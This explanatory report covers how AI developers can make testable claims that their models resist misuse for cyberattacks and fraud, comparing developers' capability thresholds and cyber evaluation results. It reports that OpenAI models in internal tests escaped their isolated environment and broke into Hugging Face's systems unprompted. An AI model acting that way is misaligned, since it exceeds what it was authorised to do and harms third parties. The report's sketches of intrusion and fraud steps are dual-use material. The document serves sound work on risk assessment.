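# How AI developers can show that their systems resist misuse for cyberattacks and fraud

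## Who asks for reassurance and what they fear

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to general-purpose models that write text and computer code on request and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Much of what makes these models useful to accountants and programmers also makes them useful to criminals. A model that can draft a polite payment reminder can also draft a fraudulent one, and a software flaw that a model finds for a company to fix could also let an attacker in. Lawmakers, regulators, security agencies, businesses and ordinary people therefore ask developers how easily criminals and hostile states could use these systems to break into computers or cheat people out of money.

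Misuse here means a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's rules. Harm that a system causes on its own initiative is a different problem, and a developer that keeps its agents under control has not shown that criminals cannot use its product. Public debate tends to conflate the two problems. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), pressure on the US government's hands-off policy grew after a series of security breaches, including the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, by a swarm of OpenAI's own agents.

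Most of these abilities are dual use, meaning they serve both defence and attack. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the capabilities that help defenders find and repair weak points are also helping malicious actors attack on a larger scale and with less skill. The defensive use is visible in public records. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 serious software flaws that notable organisations disclosed in June 2026, roughly three and a half times the monthly record from before Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of such flaws.) Owners can now fix these flaws, but attackers can read the same catalogue and try to exploit any that remain unfixed.

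A safeguard is any measure that stops, slows or detects misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or banning an account. Uplift is how much more harm an attacker can do with the model than without it. A model's English may greatly help a gang that has no fluent English speakers, but it adds little for one that already employs them.

### How an intrusion proceeds

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a mid-sized manufacturer. It starts by looking for a target, scanning the internet for machines that run outdated software and collecting employees' names and job titles from company websites and professional networks. This work is dull and involves a lot of reading, much of which a language model can do.

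Next, the attackers have to get in. They may use a password that someone else stole, or send an employee a phishing message, which tricks the reader into giving up a login or opening a harmful file. They may also exploit a software flaw. This may be a zero-day, which is unknown to anyone who could fix it, or an older flaw for which the manufacturer has not installed the fix. A model can write the phishing message in the employee's own language, with the right names and projects in it. A strong model can also study a published fix, work out which flaw it closes and write code that exploits the flaw on machines that still lack the fix.

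The first computer the attackers reach rarely holds anything worth stealing. They have to move through the network without setting off alarms, collecting passwords and permissions until they control the machines they want. A model can help them by explaining unfamiliar systems, writing small programs for each step and altering malicious software so that security products fail to recognise it. A model working as an agent can carry out some of these steps itself.

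Finally, the group copies the company's files, locks the originals with ransomware (software that blocks access until the owner pays) and demands payment. A model can search a large set of stolen documents for the most damaging ones and negotiate with the company. Spies working for a state would probably stay hidden and not demand payment.

Developers do not dispute that attackers already use AI. In Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, listed phishing, reconnaissance, malware development and evading detection among the current uses. Baker added that attackers do not need the most advanced models because "capable mid-tier systems" already give them a meaningful advantage.

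### How a fraud proceeds

Fraud takes less technical skill than cyberattacks and more patience. The costliest kind for Americans in 2025 was cryptocurrency investment fraud, with $7.2 billion in reported losses. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes how it usually works. The criminals look widely for victims through text messages, social media, advertisements and dating apps. They move the conversation to a private messaging service and win the victim's trust, often by introducing a group of supposed investment experts. The victim sends a first payment to a fake trading platform, sees fake profits and sends more, sometimes with a loan that the criminals offer. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the criminals demand taxes and fees, then disappear. Other swindlers later contact some victims and promise to recover the lost money.

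Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these schemes and use victims of human trafficking as forced labour to converse with targets. This matters for judging uplift because a language model can take over those conversations. According to the FBI, scammers already use AI to generate thousands of conversations that vary for each target, and to produce videos in which celebrities or chief executives appear to endorse an investment.

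Voice cloning, in which software imitates a particular person's voice, helps scammers most when they are trying to win a victim's trust. In a "distress" scam, the caller sounds like a grandchild in trouble. In business email compromise, where a criminal poses as an executive or a supplier, a cloned voice can back up an emailed order to wire money. Other impostors alarm their victims. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), some of the costliest impersonation scams begin with a fake security alert from a bank, after which the victim moves savings to "protect" them.

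A model seems to help least with moving the money. It can produce false paperwork or a cover story, but criminals still need bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and people. Some of those people are victims themselves. The FBI's definitions of romance and employment fraud both include victims who launder money for the criminals. In about 725 complaints in 2025, with losses of $311.8 million, the criminals sent couriers to collect cash or precious metals.

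### How large the losses are, and how much of them involves AI

The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024. Fraud accounted for 85% of the losses. Victims reported losing $8.6 billion to investment schemes, $3.0 billion to business email compromise and $2.1 billion to fake technical support. The FTC separately counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses for 2025, a record, including $3.5 billion lost to impostors. Adding the two totals could count some losses twice, because a victim can report the same loss to both agencies. In Britain, banks and other members of the trade body UK Finance reported £1.28 billion stolen through payment fraud in 2025, up 4%, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Fraud Remains a National Security Threat as Criminals Steal Almost £1.3 Billion* (2026).

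These figures cover only reported losses, and most victims do not report their losses. In AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), only 15% of victims had told federal law enforcement. Estimates that adjust for underreporting vary widely. *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026) compares the FTC's adjusted estimate of $196 billion for a single year with $12.5 billion in reported losses for 2024. Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives $148.2 billion for 2025. The first estimate is nearly sixteen times reported losses and the second about seven times, so the true scale is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

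Reported losses from ransomware are particularly misleading and badly understate the danger of intrusions. The FBI's total for 2025 is just $32 million across some 3,600 complaints. That sum normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of repair, and some organisations report no loss figure at all.

AI's share is harder still to establish. In 2025, the FBI tagged 22,364 complaints as AI-related, about 2% of all complaints, with losses of $893 million, about 4% of the total. Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of those losses. But the tag means only that the complaint mentions artificial intelligence. The tagged complaints could include one from a victim who lost money on a worthless "AI trading" product, even if no criminal used a model, but would miss one from a victim who spent weeks chatting with a machine and took it for a person. The FBI takes the gap between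 the $632 million and the more than $8 billion lost to all investment scams as a sign that many victims do not notice the AI. That may well be so, but the gap would look the same if most of the scams involved no AI.

The tag is almost useless for intrusions, because a company whose files have been locked cannot see what software the attacker used to prepare. Sixteen ransomware complaints mentioned AI, with no recorded loss. The Consumer Federation's separate figure of $6.3 billion for AI-enabled fraud does not settle the matter either. That figure and the federation's figure for overall losses are both about seven times the FBI's equivalents, which suggests that the federation scaled up the same complaints.

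Even a perfect count of crimes involving AI would not measure uplift, because some of those crimes would have happened without AI. Researchers can instead check whether the total number of victims is rising. In *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, Edelman compared polls that the research group Epoch AI ran with the pollster Ipsos in June and September 2026, and found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. This is mildly reassuring, but three months is a short time, and a poll of adults would miss most attacks on companies and governments.

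### Who is asking, and for what

On 22 June, the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint statement, *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026). They think the most advanced models will exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and they write, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They also warn that AI lowers the barriers for malicious actors and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation.

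The agencies published no data with the warning, so the forecast rests on their authority. Most of their advice is familiar, but they now give it more urgently: expose fewer systems to the internet, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse for a breach. They addressed it to boards and executives and told them to assume that breaches will occur. So the agencies are not counting on AI developers to keep attackers away from capable models. They need developers to tell them what the next model can do early enough to prepare for it.

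Businesses want similar reassurance to help them make practical decisions. A bank has to decide whether to keep accepting a familiar voice on the telephone as proof of identity, and a manufacturer has to decide how many days it can wait before installing a security update. Many firms also use the developers' models to test their own defences, and they worry that safeguards will block their legitimate work.

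Lawmakers have to decide whether to impose rules or accept promises. In late September 2026 President Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would take voluntary measures, including third-party safety assessments, in place of new federal rules. Some US states have already written duties into law. To make this decision, legislators need evidence that they can compare between companies and that does not depend on the supplier's goodwill.

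Regulators mostly act after harm has occurred. The FTC brought 40 enforcement actions against fraudulent schemes in fiscal year 2025, according to Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026). An agency that does this work can usefully ask a developer for records of what it promised, what it detected and what it did next.

In a February 2026 AP-NORC poll, 58% of US adults said they receive suspected scams every day. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reported from the same poll that about three in ten had lost money or personal information to a scam. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) puts the share lower, at 17%, but counts only people who lost money.

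Americans also expect AI to make matters worse. In Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026), 71% held that view. Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* reports that 85% of adults were concerned about cyberattacks using AI in the summer of 2025, including 27% who were only "somewhat" concerned. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 adults in late September 2026, and Brian O'Neill, an associate dean there, summarized the results by saying that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

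In the same Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies, which should trouble developers more than any other finding in the poll. International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026) reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month in which 73% were worried that those companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. A developer's own assurances will not persuade such an audience, even when good tests support them.

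### What a developer can offer in reply

Developers can use four kinds of measures. Capability tests measure what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. Safeguards are meant to keep attackers from getting that help. Access controls determine who may use which abilities, so that a hospital's security team can get help that an anonymous account cannot. Outside scrutiny lets people with no stake in the product check the other three.

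No single kind of evidence is enough. A poor score on a capability test is good evidence that a model is harmless, but it quickly goes out of date. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that OpenAI's success rate on capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% that November. OpenAI also argues that no single safeguard is sufficient in this field because attackers and defenders use overlapping techniques, so it combines access controls with monitoring and detection.

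Even with all four in place, no developer can prove what people would most like to hear, that its system will not be misused. That claim covers every user and every future request, and testers can only try a sample. Suppose they make 1,000 independent attempts to get harmful help and every one fails. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a million real attempts would produce about 3,000 successes. Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that criminals will try the same sort of thing as the testers, when they have every reason to look for something else.

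Dual use adds a difficulty that more testing cannot remove. A software owner and an attacker may use identical words to ask a model to find a weak point in the software. A criminal can also split a job into parts that each look innocent. Misuse is hard to trace afterwards because a phishing email does not show which model wrote it, so a developer that has found no misuse may have missed it.

A developer can support a narrower claim that names the attacker, the effort, the harm, the model version and the date. A hypothetical example is "In tests up to November, skilled testers with forty hours each could not get this version of the model to produce a working attack on a fully updated office network." Someone could show this claim to be false, so it offers some reassurance if nobody does.

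A developer can also make a claim about uplift, for instance that its model helps a fraudster little more than other available tools do. But such a claim covers only one product, and the total amount of crime may not follow the same pattern. If Baker is right that mid-tier systems are good enough for many attackers, a criminal turned away by one company can often get enough help elsewhere.

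## Stating a claim that can be tested

A testable claim must specify the attacker, the harm, the system and its settings, the period, and the level of risk the developer accepts. If any of these is missing, the developer can more easily explain away a successful attack. For example, it can attribute the attack to an exceptionally gifted expert if the claim doesn't specify the attacker, or to a model it has since withdrawn if the claim doesn't specify the version.

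### Choosing the attacker and the harm

The attacker and the harm come from a threat model, which describes who might attack, by what steps, with what resources and to what effect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains how large developers build one. The forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Developers usually start with the worst outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They identify these by consulting specialists and studying past disasters such as NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017. They then write a detailed scenario that specifies the attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the stages of the attack and the likely damage.

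Developers next look for bottlenecks, the steps where attackers tend to get stuck and a model could help them most. A gang that wants to extort money from a manufacturer can buy a stolen password, so help with passwords is of little use to it. But it may well lack the skill to move through the company's network unnoticed. A developer that identifies this step as the bottleneck tests its model on it and focuses its safeguards there. The developer also has to revise the scenario as real attackers change their methods.

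Starting from catastrophes draws attention away from crimes such as fraud, which do their damage through repetition. The forum also acknowledges that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and generally leave out highly skilled, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm. Evidence that novices fail to misuse a model is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence service would fail too.

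### Rewriting a promise about cyberattacks

Suppose a developer starts with the claim "Our model is safe from misuse by hackers." This covers everything from a phishing email to a blackout, so the developer first picks one harm from its threat model. It might pick working exploits for serious flaws whose fixes came out within the past month, because many companies will not have installed those fixes yet. The claim becomes "Our model will not produce working exploits for recently published flaws."

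This claim is more precise but almost certainly false, because some expert with enough time will get one. The developer therefore specifies an attacker. Amazon's cyber threshold usefully describes a "moderately skilled actor" with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive operations. Magic, a company that develops coding models, also specifies the attacker's resources. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes a Magic threshold in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). That threshold describes a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. The developer in this example chooses Amazon's attacker and allows forty hours and ordinary accounts.

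The settings matter as much as the version, because the same model may refuse an anonymous user but help a security firm that the developer has checked. For example, the test results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reflect a special form of access for defensive security work, not the default product. The claim here covers the publicly sold version 4.1 with all safeguards on. The period has to be short because people keep finding new jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to give forbidden help despite its safeguards). Ninety days is reasonable, with a new test after any change to the model.

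Developers seldom put a number on the risk they accept. The AI company xAI has done so for biology and chemistry, where METR quotes its rule that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. But a rate per request can mislead. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who tried twenty times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The developer does better to state the risk per attacker:

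> For 90 days after release, fewer than one in twenty attackers with undergraduate-level training, each working forty hours through ordinary accounts, will get version 4.1 with its public safeguards to produce a working exploit for a serious flaw published in the previous month.

Sixty testers could check this at release. If they all fit the description and fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A single success would raise that limit to nearly 8% and leave the claim unsupported. Even if all 60 failed, a bank could not conclude anything about experts or phishing from the test.

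### Rewriting a promise about fraud

The claim "We prohibit the use of our model for scams" is loose in another way. It describes the developer's rules and not their effect, so it would still be true if every scammer used the model.

Counting successes works for exploits but not for scams, because a scam consists of hundreds of friendly messages, almost any of which an honest user could have asked for. Whether the model writes one such message matters much less than how many victims one criminal can handle at once. The developer therefore measures harm as the number of conversations a scammer can carry from first contact to a request for money.

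The attacker is a worker in an investment fraud operation who has a script but no fluent English. The settings include account bans as well as refusals. Since the developer may notice a suspicious pattern only after some weeks, the period has to run to months. A limit of zero would make no sense, because the worker could manage some of these conversations with a translation program. The claim therefore needs a baseline, meaning the situation against which the developer measures any added harm:

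> In the six months after version 4.1 is released, a scam worker who is not fluent in English and uses it through ordinary accounts will reach the point of asking for money in at most 10% more conversations than the same worker could with the best free tools available on release day. This claim applies with refusals and account bans in force.

This claim is harder to check than the one about exploits. Testers need people to play the victims, and the result depends heavily on the baseline. If the free tools are already good, a model could write an entire scam and still pass.

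### How developers set capability thresholds

Developers rarely publish claims this narrow. They more often publish capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. A threshold determines when a developer should strengthen its safeguards, but showing that those safeguards work requires a testable claim about them.

Developers could also use training compute or a direct estimate of risk as the trigger. Compute is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger, while risk estimates depend on forecasts that nobody can make reliably. Most members of the forum have settled on capabilities as a compromise. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets the threshold at the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. It also sets an earlier alert threshold,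 so that a model does not pass the main threshold unnoticed between two rounds of testing.

OpenAI has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it removes obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it meets either of these conditions:

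- Without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking well-protected targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to meet that threshold. It still planned to release Astra because it believed that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It gave no figure to support that judgement, so outsiders could check more easily whether Astra crossed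 the threshold than whether the response was adequate. The framework's wording may also change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August because its models were approaching or reaching the levels it had anticipated.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines its cyber threshold by harm rather than by particular feats. Under version 3.0 of its framework, as quoted by METR, a model reaches the threshold if it gives enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Version 3.1, from April 2026, keeps cyber as a category. A model that helped thousands of mediocre gangs exploit old flaws might reach Google's threshold without meeting either of OpenAI's Critical conditions. Google's wording therefore covers more kinds of danger but leaves more to judgement. The forum concedes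 that developers have not agreed on what terms such as "significant" uplift mean.

Anthropic appears to have no cyber threshold. The thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. In an earlier version, Anthropic listed sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks as a capability to investigate and explained that the exact threshold was not yet clear. The current policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic deals with other harms elsewhere, partly through its usage policy. Anthropic may well protect a model heavily against hackers, but outsiders cannot use this policy to hold it to a cyber threshold.

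### Whether fraud should have a threshold

Among the frameworks that METR and the forum compared, only Meta's sets an explicit threshold for fraud. As of January 2026, one of its three cyber outcomes was "widespread economic damage" to people or companies through long-running, large-scale scams. In the matching scenario, a model runs whole scams automatically, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market. This threshold is high, since a model could do all the talking in a scam compound and still not meet it if people moved the money.

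Other frameworks come close to covering fraud. Microsoft's "medium" cyber level includes help with simple phishing and social engineering. Google has a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the version METR quotes concerns systematic changes to beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and does not mention fraud.

The gap exists mainly because developers wrote these frameworks to prevent catastrophes, while fraud causes many small losses. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, and scams are not novel. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.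 The average complaint to the FBI in 2025 involved a loss of about $20,700. It would take about 48,000 such complaints to reach $1 billion, and they would not normally count as one incident.

The case for a fraud threshold is based on total fraud losses, which victims reported to the FBI that year at more than seventeen times California's limit. A threshold would also commit developers to testing for fraud before release, which most of their frameworks do not currently require.

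On the other side, the ability scammers need most is fluent, friendly conversation, which ordinary models already have. A threshold at that level would apply to nearly every model, but if it were set at full automation, it might not apply to any until much of the damage had happened. Banks may be better placed to stop scams because they can act when the money moves. Halting development, the most drastic response in these frameworks, also seems out of proportion to a crime that is widespread even without AI.

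These objections are good reasons not to copy the cyber thresholds for fraud, but they do not rule out a lighter threshold. In April 2026 Google introduced "tracked capability levels", which impose proportionate duties for significant risks below its critical levels. Google does not apply them to fraud, but a developer could set a similar threshold based on volume, such as the number of victims one criminal can handle, and respond with extra testing and monitoring.

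### Misuse and the model's own acts

All these claims about attackers assume that a person wants the harm. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests with reduced safeguards escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Proof that the models refused every criminal's request would not have covered this case, because no criminal had made a request.

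A model that never goes beyond its instructions may still follow instructions from a criminal. OpenAI now treats misuse and unauthorised acts by the model as separate pathways to harm and requires safeguards against both. Its Critical threshold can apply to either, because it describes what a model can do, regardless of who initiates the act. But the two kinds of safeguard need different evidence. Testers check for misuse by trying to get forbidden help from the model, and for unauthorised acts by giving it legitimate work and watching whether it goes beyond what it was authorised to do.

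### The dispute over the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse a finding about uplift. A scam might take a criminal 100 hours without AI, 40 hours with existing tools and 38 hours with a new model. The new model saves 62 hours compared with no AI, but only two compared with existing tools. If a rival already sells a model that cuts the work to 37 hours, the new one saves no further time.

Developers use all three comparisons. METR quotes a Google threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that measures added harm against a world without generative AI. Amazon sets its thresholds at material uplift beyond what public research and existing tools, such as internet search, provide. Google also considers rival models when deciding whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. If those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google considers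 the added risk from its own release likely to be low.

Anthropic has given the fullest argument for taking rivals into account. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever others did. Anthropic reasons that society's risk depends on all developers together, and that if only the careful ones paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

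This argument is persuasive where a criminal can switch suppliers at no cost. It is much weaker once every developer relies on it. If each new model makes an attack 5% cheaper than the best rival does, each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, yet after ten releases the attack costs 40% less. A developer that points to a rival's weak safeguards also needs evidence that they are weak, and it may have tested them far less than its own.

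A fixed baseline prevents this drift. For example, OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons uses the tools available in 2021. But a fixed baseline becomes less realistic over time, since few criminals in 2026 are limited to the tools of 2021. The right comparison also depends on the decision. A bank planning its defences needs to know how much AI as a whole helps fraudsters, while a regulator deciding whether to block one release needs to know how much help that release adds. A developer can report both figures, state the tools and date used as the baseline for each, and keep the same baselines across releases.

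## Testing what the model could do in a cyberattack

A developer that has set a capability threshold has to test whether its model has reached it. Testers first switch off the model's safeguards, because a refusal would hide an ability that a jailbreak might later bring out. The tests range from simple puzzles that a computer can mark to realistic trials in which experts watch the model work on real products.

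### Capture-the-flag puzzles

Capture-the-flag exercises are easy to mark because the model either retrieves the hidden text or does not. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses about 95 narrow tasks on skills such as finding software flaws, breaking encryption and working out what a program does without its source code. It grades the tasks by the expertise a person would need to solve them, from a technical background with little security experience to an expert's ten or more years of experience.

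AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, and that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in April 2026. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's figures from later that spring: 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The gap between the two models is smaller than the gap between Mythos Preview's own two scores, so the ranking is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is more capable.

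These puzzles have become too easy to show which of the strongest models is more capable. OpenAI retired its own set before it assessed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Each puzzle also tests only one skill, whereas an intruder has to carry out dozens of steps in sequence and recover when one fails.

### Exploits for known flaws

In the next kind of test, the model receives a known flaw and must try to write a working exploit. ExploitBench contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript code. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable source code, a short description and the fix. A criminal who studies a newly published fix in order to attack machines that still lack it starts with much the same material.

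The grader checks for 16 signs of progress, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses. The model has five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if at least one reaches that last stage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026), which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports a score of 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

A model can get a perfect score under these rules even if some of its attempts fail. If it succeeds in 60% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent, it has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of solving a given flaw within five attempts and about a 66% chance of solving all 41. That would still be alarming, because a criminal could also make five attempts at each flaw.

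OpenAI doubted the result for a different reason, contamination, which occurs when a test's material, or something close to it, was in the model's training data, so that the model can reproduce an answer instead of working it out. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw that the task supplied, then recalled another V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, and successfully exploited that one. Recalling old flaws is useful against victims who run old software, but it doesn't show how well the model would exploit a flaw published after its training.

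OpenAI therefore collected a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in its exploits. Astra could not have recalled these from its training data. However, 20 flaws in one piece of software are a narrow sample.

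Astra scored lower on a harder benchmark, ExploitGym, whose 869 challenges cover ordinary programs and the Linux operating system as well as V8. ExploitGym gives no credit for partial progress, and an AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw, so Astra's earlier use of a different flaw would have counted as a failure. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, from the same month. Readers who saw only the 100% or only the 42.4% would form quite different impressions of the model.

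Anthropic also uses ExploitBench and ExploitGym. In a system card from August 2026 or later, it described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as its strongest released models in cyber work, and Mythos 5.1 scored well above Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks. Those results predate version 5.2 of Fable and Mythos, so they may understate what Anthropic's current models can do.

### Simulated networks

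Writing an exploit is only one part of an intrusion. To test the rest, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

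These networks had no defenders or security software, and models lost no points for setting off alarms. A model could therefore get full marks for an attack that a bank's security team would have caught quickly. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside them.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. It represents a firm that does sensitive commercial research. The firm has separate corporate, management and research systems, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs software on its machines to detect malicious activity. AISI did not plant a route for the attacker to find. The model began with a connection to the network but no login, and it had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research system.

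*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra completed 11, and an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). At $168 per run, an attacker could try a hundred such networks for about $17,000, so the cost of running the model would deter very few criminal groups.

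Some conditions made Zero Energy easier to attack than a well-run network. A misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer computers they were supposed to break into first. AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for stored passwords, because the set worked badly in the simulation. No security staff were watching the network or responding to alerts. In other ways, a real company may be easier to attack, because it has employees to trick and forgotten old machines, which Zero Energy lacked. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so the result is a poor guide to attacks on cloud services.

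AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so readers cannot yet use the range to compare them with Claude Mythos 5.2 or Google's Gemini 4. AISI expects to test other laboratories' models.

### Searching real products for unknown flaws

The most realistic tests use software and devices that people own. OpenAI tested Astra on a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, both hardened with strong protections against attack. OpenAI's experts supervised the work and checked the results, but they could not suggest ideas or steer the model away from dead ends, which human researchers normally do. Astra had the source code, common debugging tools, access to the web and up to 64 helper agents.

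Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra needed less than 12 hours to find several previously unknown flaws in the operating system and write an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

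OpenAI based its Critical rating of Astra in September 2026 partly on this evidence. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High.

OpenAI also had an outside company, Irregular, test Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges that use current products with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of the challenges. It found a flaw in a popular database system that let it run commands on the server, and another in a browser's JavaScript engine. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier between a web page's code and the rest of the computer, so a real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past it.

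Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had labelled Easy, 30% of the Medium ones, 39% of the Hard ones and none of the seven Elite ones. The labels are predictions, and the higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that they are only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

This seems to contradict what OpenAI's own experts saw when Astra broke into two hardened products. But the two teams used different targets and may have given the model different amounts of time and help. Seven challenges is also a very small sample. If Astra could beat a third of all such targets, it would fail all seven about 6% of the time.

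OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so two successes do not quite show that the model meets it, and the designation rests partly on judgement. OpenAI was right to err toward the higher rating, because selling a dangerous model with safeguards meant for a weaker one would be worse than inconveniencing legitimate users with an unnecessary Critical rating. The Zero Energy results three months later also suggest the rating was sound.

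How far Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol depends heavily on the test:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench: analysing 262 programs without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Sandbox Bench: attacking software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| FrontierCyber: attacking real products | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Irregular, September 2026 |
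| CyScenarioBench: ten long, multi-stage operations, average success | 27% | 59% | Irregular, September 2026 |
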